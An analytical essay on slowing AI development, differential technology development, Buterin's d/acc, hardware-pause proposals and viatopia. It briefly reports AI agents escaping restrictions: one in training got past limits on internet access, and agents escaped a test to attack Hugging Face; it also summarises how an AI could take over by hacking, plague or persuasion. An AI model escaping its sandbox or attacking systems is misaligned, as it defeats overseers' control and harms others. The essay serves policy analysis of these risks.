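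The closest precedent for pausing AI development may be the pause that biologists called in 1974. They stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and then resumed. The pause worked because few laboratories could do the experiments and the scientists knew what they wanted to find out before resuming. There are also few leading AI companies, and they depend on advanced chips that only a handful of factories can make. But they have far more money at stake than the biologists had, and if cheaper methods let smaller groups build equally powerful AI, a pause will become harder to enforce.

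### The pauses of 2026

AI companies ignored a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked them to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but some did pause in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. The pause lasted only two weeks for the training that prepares models for release, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026), and the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

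In one of the incidents that followed, an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it later said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the end of November it was still unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

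Anthropic says it has slowed down without an incident to prompt it. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait before using new models to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. In the example above, with a 14-day wait, a company that needed 120 days per generation would still build about six generations instead of seven. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* observed that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after his September essay.

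The company did use the time for safety work. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Since mid-October it has also given access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. That weakens the plan considerably, because outsiders who see only part of a company's work can't confirm that it has slowed down.

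Nobody outside the companies can compel any of this. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). These measures might expose careless work, but none limits how fast a company may advance. Trump had already refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

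OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's outline. The company wants limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, but it proposed no means of enforcing them. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expects research to continue at the same rate but thinks companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would do little about the danger Amodei describes, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test and were not part of a public product.

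In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting the industry decide at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve its lead. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. These facts are a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but they don't count against a binding law. Amodei now says he wants such a law, and Anthropic's lobbyists could support or oppose it in public.

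### Rivals who may not slow down

The usual objection to slowing down is that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. A numerical example can show when this is right. Suppose two rivals each value winning the race at 100, finishing together at 60 and finishing second at 30. If either of them races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

When the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the figure Ord gave for AI, racing against a rival who goes slowly is worth 90 on average. Going slowly together is worth 60, so each side races, but when both race, each can expect only 54. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides make the choice that suits them individually and both end up worse off. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, racing alone is worth only 50, and each side would rather go slowly as long as the other does. In this example, each side needs a penalty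 to keep it from racing when the chance is below 40%, while at higher chances each mainly needs proof that the other has slowed down.

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether cooperation is possible. They also show why Amodei wants outside evaluators, who could provide the proof, and a law that could impose the penalty.

Neither yet exists between the United States and China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China and make American models harder to steal or copy. The United States could then use part of its lead to work on safety. This is a reasonable answer for a slowdown of months, but a one-year lead allows at most one year of delay. This approach also makes his third step harder. The Global Times,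 a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would give each side a way to learn of the other's accidents, but it is far short of an agreement on speed.

### Lives lost to waiting

Amodei takes seriously the accelerationists' argument that delay causes deaths. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Buterin is uneasy about slowing even a single field, because progress in one field often depends on progress in others.

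Advocates of slowing reply that they want to delay only the most dangerous systems, and that doctors can go on using existing AI. The reduction in risk could also far outweigh the six million deaths that a year's delay would cause in the earlier example. If Ord's one-in-ten estimate is right, and an extra year of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, that year would save an average of 80 million lives among people alive today.

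Whether a delay would reduce the risk depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He says researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but it is his judgement and has not yet been tested, because the known pauses and delays of 2026 lasted only weeks.

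## The view that protective technology should be accelerated first

Supporters of **differential technology development** want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They think people will probably invent most of the dangerous ones sooner or later, so they try to get the protective ones invented first. People can start building protections without first delaying the dangerous technologies.

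People practised this approach long before it had a name. During China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies in order to limit the harm from others. The Mohists wanted to make wars of conquest impractical, but they failed, and by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals.

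### Why the order of inventions matters

The modern idea comes from Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) warned that accelerating progress might be bringing humanity to a critical phase, and proposed holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom later put forward the "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If the conjecture is true, banning an invention can only delay it.

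Sandberg's survey of past bans gives the conjecture partial support. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but failed because code was too easy to copy. A treaty against blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998, has been much more successful. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Cheap technologies that many people want are the hardest to stop, so the order of arrival matters most for them.

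Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. Sandberg was one of the authors. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology:

- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons are an example, although Sandberg notes that the US military may for years have set the codes to a row of zeros.
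- **Defensive technologies** leave the danger as it is and reduce the harm, as a vaccine does.
- **Substitute technologies** do the same job with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced those damaging the ozone layer.

The approach works only if someone can foresee what an invention will do and can also change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors found that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps these conditions and uses its title as the approach's new name.

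Sandberg uses vaccines to illustrate the value of developing technologies in a better order. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began making long sea voyages, and says that the reverse order would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. That is too confident, because inventing a vaccine early doesn't guarantee that it reaches the people at risk. Somebody would still have had to carry it across the Atlantic and give it to people whom the Europeans were conquering.

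### Clean air before designer viruses

Suppose that in ten years anyone with some training will be able to design a virus that could cause a pandemic, and that each year after that there is a 2% chance somebody releases one. If good protection takes 20 years to build, the world will be exposed for ten years, with about an 18% chance of a release. If governments have the protection ready in 12 years, the exposure lasts two years and the chance falls to about 4%. Delaying the design tools by five years, with protection still taking 20, would lower the chance only to about 10%. The risk depends on the time between the arrival of the tools and the arrival of the protection, so bringing both forward by a year would not change it.

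In *d/acc* (2025), an update to his 2023 essay, Buterin imagines how such protection would stop an outbreak in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect a new virus in a room within 15 minutes. About 60% of people voluntarily put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

This would work if it brought the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, because the outbreak would then shrink. Suppose the number starts at 3 and clean air halves transmission. If the 60% of people who take precautions each infect 60% fewer people, transmission falls by another 36%, which brings the number to 0.96.

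| Protection | Reproduction number | New cases in the tenth round of infection, starting from 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| Precautions only | 1.92 | 681,000 |
| Clean air only | 1.5 | 57,700 |
| Both | 0.96 | 665 |

In this example, the two measures together stop the outbreak, though neither does alone. They would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, which can infect about 15 people per case where nobody is immune. The same measures would only bring that down to 4.8. To stop an engineered virus that contagious, people would need much cleaner air or a vaccine within weeks.

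Clean air also works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, and it is very hard to use as a weapon. Other kinds of protection are less clear-cut. Verdon's warning about laboratory escapes applies to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. Sandberg would rather fund vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses. He also wants better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because a list of known dangerous viruses may not include a newly designed one.

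### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's programme combines this approach with a distrust of concentrated power. The "d" in its name can also stand for "differential". He starts from the **offence-defence balance**, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes power and never gives it up. Easy defence gives people less reason to police one another. If computers are secure, for example, governments don't need to violate people's privacy to hunt down every hacker.

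*My techno-optimism* divides defence into four domains.

| Domain | Main dangers | Some of Buterin's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, spam and theft of data | Security chips in phones, safer operating systems, cryptography |
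| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief who breaks into an account is in the wrong, but people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with this by showing notes that users from across the political spectrum approve of, so a large majority on one side isn't enough. For cyber defence, Buterin is particularly keen on zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves and reveal nothing else. A voter could prove that she is a citizen without revealing which citizen she is.

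Buterin argues in the 2025 update that each part of the programme needs the others. Decentralised technology without defence might prevent a dictatorship by one particular group, but would still leave everyone open to attack. A central authority that provides the defence may itself be the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. And a society that tries to defend itself without advancing its technology will lose ground to whoever cheats.

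His own examples don't always have all these qualities. He praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. It was a valuable defence, but it belongs to SpaceX, so the company's owner, Elon Musk, could decide where Ukraine had a connection. In 2022, Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

### Whether easy defence makes people free

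Buterin also claims that easy defence helps free government survive. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and mountains make invasion difficult. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, peoples lived beyond the reach of lowland states. Buterin contrasts both with the open steppes of Eurasia, which he calls the exact opposite of a governance utopia.

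The Swiss case is weaker than it looks. French armies overran the country in 1798 and imposed a centralised republic, although it collapsed within five years. The government that the mountains protected also denied women the vote in federal elections until 1971. Zomia supports the claim better, but Scott ended his account around the middle of the twentieth century because roads, aircraft and modern communications had by then let governments reach the hills.

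The steppes are also a mixed case, because open country made it easy to escape as well as to attack. From about the fifteenth century, runaway serfs and others formed Cossack communities there and elected their own leaders. But they could not hold out against a large state forever, and in 1775 Catherine the Great's army destroyed the stronghold of the Zaporozhian Cossacks.

Japan is a clearer counterexample. The sea helped it repel two Mongol invasions, and no foreign power occupied it until 1945, yet the Tokugawa shoguns ran a military government there for more than 250 years. Medieval castles are another counterexample, because they were excellent defences that also let lords dominate the peasants around them. Buterin says he wants defence like that of Switzerland, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

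A handful of chosen examples can't settle the question, but they suggest that easy defence helps a community keep outsiders from ruling it, and that the freedom of the people inside depends on who controls the defence. This favours technologies ordinary people can own and use themselves, such as masks and encryption, over those that only a government or a large company can run.

### Telling defence from attack

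Many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. Nielsen points out that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and that a government could kill people in another country by withholding a vaccine, which wouldn't make the vaccine an offensive weapon. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, although people can honestly disagree about that too. Purely protective technology can also help an attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

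AI research has the same difficulty. Researchers developed methods for training AI to follow human instructions partly to make it safer, but those methods also made chatbots more useful, which attracted more money to the AI race. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a technology can preserve the status quo without being defensive. A dictator's surveillance system, for example, preserves the existing order by attacking the people who want to change it.

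Buterin accepts that the categories, like "freedom" and "equality", have blurred edges, but thinks the principle is still useful. That is reasonable for clear cases, such as air filters, but inventors and governments have often misjudged less obvious ones. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg, who tells both stories, thinks a technology's effects are easier to predict when its danger follows from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe the effects.

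Someone has to judge which technologies to build, and decentralising that judgement makes both protective and dangerous technologies more likely to be built. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something that would be a mistake to build, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call this the "unilateralist's curse". The same arithmetic favours protective technologies. If 20 funders each independently have only a 10% chance of recognising the value of a protective technology, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 88%.

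This is why Nielsen thinks d/acc is a good start but not enough. He worries about "recipes for ruin", which are like the black balls in Bostrom's urn and would be trivial to make once people knew how. Enthusiasm for defence doesn't show that every such recipe has an antidote. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if any do, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is to avoid discovering them.

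### Who pays for protection

Nielsen's other main objection is that Buterin asks developers to build protective technology but doesn't explain how to change the market so that they will. Companies supply less protection than people collectively want because safety is partly a public good, so people benefit whether or not they pay. If one office cleans its air, for example, its workers infect fewer people elsewhere, but those people don't pay the office for that. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

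In 2021, Buterin funded Balvi, an organisation that pays for open-source research on airborne disease, with what he calls an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Balvi has supported vaccines, air testing and ultraviolet light. This work looks valuable, but a civilisation can't rely on windfalls to fund its defences.

In the 2025 update, Buterin proposes better ways to divide money among projects. One is quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up people's donations to each project. To find the ideal total, you add the square roots of the donations and square the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it is $100. The formula rewards projects that help many people. Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest, and that useful software nobody notices gets nothing. In his newer idea, deep funding, a jury compares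 small numbers of projects in detail, while competing AI models estimate the remaining comparisons. The jury's answers determine which models' estimates are used.

Both schemes could improve how people divide a fund, but someone still has to provide the money. Governments are the obvious source, since they already pay for armies and public health. Early purchases can also make a technology permanently cheaper. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase) cut the price by 89%. If ultraviolet lamps or air testers followed a similar curve, a government that bought the first expensive ones would lower the price for every later buyer.

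Even if the money is available, Nielsen doubts that open-source technology gives power to ordinary people. Anyone may legally change the code of an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill and time to do it. He therefore thinks technology concentrates control among the people who make the tools. Powerful AI might eventually rewrite the browser for its user, but Nielsen expects this to help only somewhat, because saying exactly what you want is also a difficult skill.

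### If superintelligence arrives first

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said d/acc might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but it could be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, people would have to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. Buterin proposed no specific way to do this in 2023, but he now offers two.

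Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability, which would make people pay for the harm their AI causes. He prefers it to detailed regulation because rules go out of date. For example, a failed Californian bill of 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by the end of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Buterin would put much of the liability on users, since they decide how to use the AI, and large customers would then demand safe products from developers. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

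Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for the largest ones. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability also does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence.

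If liability is not enough, he would support a "soft pause" on hardware. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In the more advanced version, each industrial AI chip would contain a lock that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. Laptops and phones would not have the lock.

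This is an ingenious answer to the fear that a pause needs an all-powerful enforcer, because the signatories could not use the lock to spy on anyone or single out an enemy. But all three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing, and so could a hacker who disrupted one signatory's systems. A pause would also switch off large AI systems that defenders were using. And the lock would have to be in the chips before the emergency, but companies already own huge numbers of chips without it and would need years to replace them.

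Buterin calls both measures temporary, since whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The pause would give people time to build defences. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. The Covid vaccines give some support to a weaker version of that claim. Regulators authorised the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, while most earlier vaccines had taken many years. But the Covid vaccines relied on decades of earlier research, and the emergency did not lead most countries to clean the air in their buildings.

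It is also unclear whether any defences would hold. Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking people's computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defence closely match these. Even incomplete defences might slow a hostile AI enough for people to notice and respond. But the list contains only methods humans have thought of, and a system far more intelligent than its opponents might find others. Defences against such a system are also much harder to test than defences against human attackers.

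Sandberg would therefore apply differential development to AI, by advancing research on how to give AI safe motives faster than research that makes it more powerful. He also reports an argument for developing AI sooner, which is that a safe superintelligence might protect people from dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology, so it would be better for it to arrive before them. People who agree that protective technology should come first can therefore disagree about how fast to develop AI, depending on whether they see it mainly as a danger or as a protection.

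### Restricted hacking tools in 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to choose which part of d/acc to follow. Their strongest models had become very good at finding weaknesses in software, a skill that can be used to repair programs or break into them. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for selected users, with a programme called Daybreak to widen access. The idea was that defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools.

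This is differential development in practice, because the companies changed who received an ability and when, without trying to abolish it. It was probably safer than giving everyone the tools at once. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to fix a program and then get every user to install the fix. A large bank might do that in days, but a small hospital might take months, so the head start matters most to the slowest defenders.

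But the companies decided who counted as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a small firm in a country a company distrusts, may need the tools as much as a bank does but have no right to them. An organisation refused access could become a more attractive target, because its rivals' systems are now harder to break into. The arrangement was defensive, but not decentralised or democratic. *Thinking Out Loud*, a post on the forum of the Summer of Protocols research programme, had described this tension between safety through concentration and individual autonomy, and suggested that it becomes more obvious as the risks grow.

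Releasing the models openly would have solved the problem of favouritism, but it would also have given attackers the same tools on the same day. A better compromise is to restrict the tool but share what it produces. If a selected company finds and repairs a weakness in open-source software, everyone can install the repair, even people without access to the AI. This still favours those who update quickly, because attackers can study the repair to find the weakness. It would also help if an independent body chose the early users under published rules and heard appeals from those it refused, because each AI company would then have less power over who gets to defend themselves.

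## The view that society should name what it is accelerating toward

A society could have clean air, secure computers and widely shared power and still not know what to do with them. Some philosophers think people should work this out early, but they disagree about how much of the goal anyone can usefully describe in advance.

### Three kinds of destination

A **utopia** is a full description of an ideal society. Plato's *Republic*, for instance, covers who rules, who fights, how children grow up and which kinds of music people may hear. A plan that detailed gives clear instructions, but people who follow it will also carry out its mistakes.

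The philosopher Karl Popper attacked utopian planning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and recommended "piecemeal engineering", in which a government finds the worst evils and fights them one at a time. He argued that people can agree that a famine is terrible more easily than they can agree on what a perfect society would be. If a small reform fails, people can see why and undo it, whereas if a government remakes everything at once, nobody can tell which part failed. Such a plan also needs a strong central authority, which will be tempted to ignore or silence the people it harms.

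Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, later coined the word **protopia** for a society that gets slightly better each year. He expects new technologies to create almost as many problems as they solve, leaving small net gains that add up over time.

The philosopher Will MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, rejects both aiming for a perfect society and solving problems one by one as guides to the arrival of superintelligence. He notes that every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. But he also thinks AI will bring many huge problems at once, so people who solve them one by one will need some way to decide which come first. He proposes aiming instead for **viatopia**, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best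 future". Society could work toward this state before choosing a final goal, just as lost walkers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to go, and a teenager can get a good education before choosing a career.

The three approaches would give different guidance to a government deciding whether to let companies build more powerful AI as fast as possible, in the hope of curing diseases sooner, or hold them back for two years of safety work.

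| Destination | What the government would ask | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utopia | Does the ideal society include such AI? | A firm yes or no, depending on the utopia |
| Protopia | Which problem is most urgent today? | Speed up, as long as disease kills far more people than AI does |
| Viatopia | Which choice leaves people better able to choose well later? | Slow down if two years would make AI much safer, and otherwise speed up |

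MacAskill says protopianism either can't settle this choice or may encourage people to pursue quick gains that harm the long term. That is a little unfair to Popper, who liked small reforms because people could reverse them. A follower of Popper might refuse to build a superintelligence because nobody could undo the mistake.

Viatopia doesn't settle the choice either without an estimate of what the two years would achieve. A government aiming for viatopia would treat a permanent loss of the ability to steer as worse than a delay in reaching the benefits, though people would die waiting for a cure during that delay.

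### What a viatopia would contain

MacAskill builds his account on an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rational people would want whatever else they wanted, and called the answers "primary goods". They include health, freedom of thought, a free choice of occupation and wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies also have primary goods, which would help them whatever future their members were aiming for:

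- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other wasteful conflict
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

Most of these conditions, such as abundance and advanced technology, are useful for almost any purpose, so they would help a tyrant as much as a free people. MacAskill therefore adds others that help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people achieve what they value, and its institutions should be hard to overturn. He calls the whole list provisional.

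In a comment on the essay, David Mathers noted that the list doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This is a serious gap, because Rawls asked how a society should share primary goods, whereas MacAskill's list covers only how much a society has in total. MacAskill came closer to filling the gap in an earlier description, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, of a society in which many moral points of view could flourish. That would be hard to achieve under a single ruler.

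He also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If the 40% chance is of a tyranny worth minus 50 instead, the expected value is 40 and the society does not qualify. A society certain to reach a pleasant but limited future worth 30 does not qualify either.

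Under this definition, a society with equal chances of the best outcome and extinction scores exactly 50 and counts as a viatopia, even though it lacks the very low risk on MacAskill's own list. His second version, for people who don't think value fits on a numerical scale, requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version is a much better fit for the idea of a safe place to stop and think.

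Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopias would be any better at describing viatopias. The best reply is that people have more experience relevant to viatopias. They can compare countries with and without a free press and see which ones correct their mistakes, but nobody has observed a perfect society. That experience is better than none, though it may not carry over to a world with superintelligence.

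Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether a debate had gone well. He thinks solving this problem would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about values, and that the solution would have to convince nearly everyone. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that AI could help people reflect on their values without promoting any one moral theory. But he worries that AI models will flatter people and reinforce their political biases, and he pointed out that a handful of people at a few companies decide how the models behave.

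MacAskill presented the January essay as the first in a series and promised to describe a viatopia more concretely in later ones. The *William MacAskill* page at Forethought, the non-profit where he works, lists his work to late April 2026 and has no second essay with viatopia in its title. It does list a January article on a global convention to govern the rapid AI progress he expects. Such a convention would be one way to reach a viatopia.

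### What detailed utopias are good for

A detailed description of a utopia can show people that they want something different from what they say they want, even if nobody should try to build one from a blueprint. Leaders of AI companies usually promise cures, prosperity and better education. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that people have all of these, that technology has reached its limits, and that people govern themselves wisely. He then asks what would make their lives worth living.

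Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". It is the easier part of the problem, since people could still raise children, keep fit, learn and shop for presents. In "deep redundancy", people's efforts outside work lose their practical point too. A drug gives the benefits of exercise, a machine can put knowledge directly into someone's brain, and software picks better presents than the giver could. A robot might even do much of a parent's job better than the parent does.

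Bostrom offers five defences against the fear that such a life would be empty:

1. People could feel intense pleasure.
2. Their experiences could also have depth, as when someone understands a great truth or loves a piece of music.
3. They could be active for the sake of the activity, as children are when they play.
4. They could give themselves artificial purposes, like the rules and goals of a game.
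5. Their relationships and traditions could give them things to do that nobody else could do for them.

The fifth seems the most promising way of saving real purpose. If a daughter promised her mother that she would lay flowers on her grave herself, having a machine lay them would not keep the promise. Still, this leaves people with far fewer purposes than they have now. A doctor who most values being needed by her patients would lose something in Bostrom's world, however happy she became.

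Iain Banks's Culture, whose humans Buterin regards as the pets of machines, provides a similar test. Its citizens don't need money and can leave. Anyone who says they want only health, plenty and personal freedom should be delighted to move there, so if they hesitate, they must also value something else, such as being useful or governing themselves. Banks recognised this in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), where he wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". Its citizens try to satisfy that urge by interfering in less fortunate civilisations.

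People may also be reluctant to move because they are attached to what is familiar. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a study published in 2010. He asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been a computer simulation, which they could now leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about the real life, nearly half chose to stay. People usually say they would refuse to enter such a simulation, so part of their objection may be to the change. People born in the Culture would have the same bias. Their contentment would be weak evidence that they had chosen well, because people can grow attached to almost any way of life they know.

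### The long reflection

If people don't know what they want, they could try to find out before doing anything irreversible. This is the purpose of the **long reflection**, which Ord's plan places after existential security. MacAskill has also promoted the idea and now regards it as one possible form of viatopia.

Supporters of a long reflection have suggested very different lengths for it. Ord wrote of centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and gave the decision to spread to the stars as an example of one that might need such a wait (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating what has value for 10,000 years. He had in mind Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics very seriously but still defended slavery, and he suspects that people today are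 making mistakes just as bad.

If civilisation lasts a billion years, waiting 10,000 years to reflect would take up only 0.001% of its history, so the wait would be worthwhile if it improved the rest by more than that. If humanity lasts only a million years, like a typical species, the share is 1%. But this calculation leaves out how the sacrifice is distributed. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker points out that about 500 generations would have to give up new technologies for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us.

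Felix Stocker also doubts that humanity could even start the long reflection. People might need a world government or a single dominant power to end the risk of nuclear war, and they might first enhance their own brains to reason better about values. Both are momentous decisions of the kind the reflection was supposed to examine. The forum entry *Long reflection* concludes that safety and keeping options open constantly trade off against each other, so it may make no sense to treat them as two separate stages.

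Somebody might break the reflection once it had begun. The first group to settle the galaxy could gain enormously, and the more people expected a rival to try, the less they would gain by waiting. If 100 groups could each break the reflection, a 90% chance that none of them would do so for 10,000 years would require each group's chance of breaking it to be no more than about one in 95,000 per century. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold so many people back for so long.

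The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks the problem is even wider, because most irreversible changes come from many small choices that add up over decades until reversing them is impractical, rather than from a dramatic decision such as launching a starship. A body that prevented all such changes would have to interfere in people's lives far more than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson also fears that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required near-unanimous agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

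Some defenders reply that Hanson has different values. A commenter under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* noted that Hanson isn't trying to make the distant future good by present standards, so he sees little benefit in a period designed for that purpose. This may explain his view of the benefits, but it doesn't answer his point about enforcement, which should worry people with ordinary values at least as much.

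A better reply is to ask for less than a complete freeze on progress. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal, and nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected. The essay still favors reflection before anyone spreads across the cosmos and transforms it. That would require a ban on a few enormous projects, but the rest of life could go on changing. The ban would not stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes, but those have always happened, and no one has shown that they usually lead to traps.

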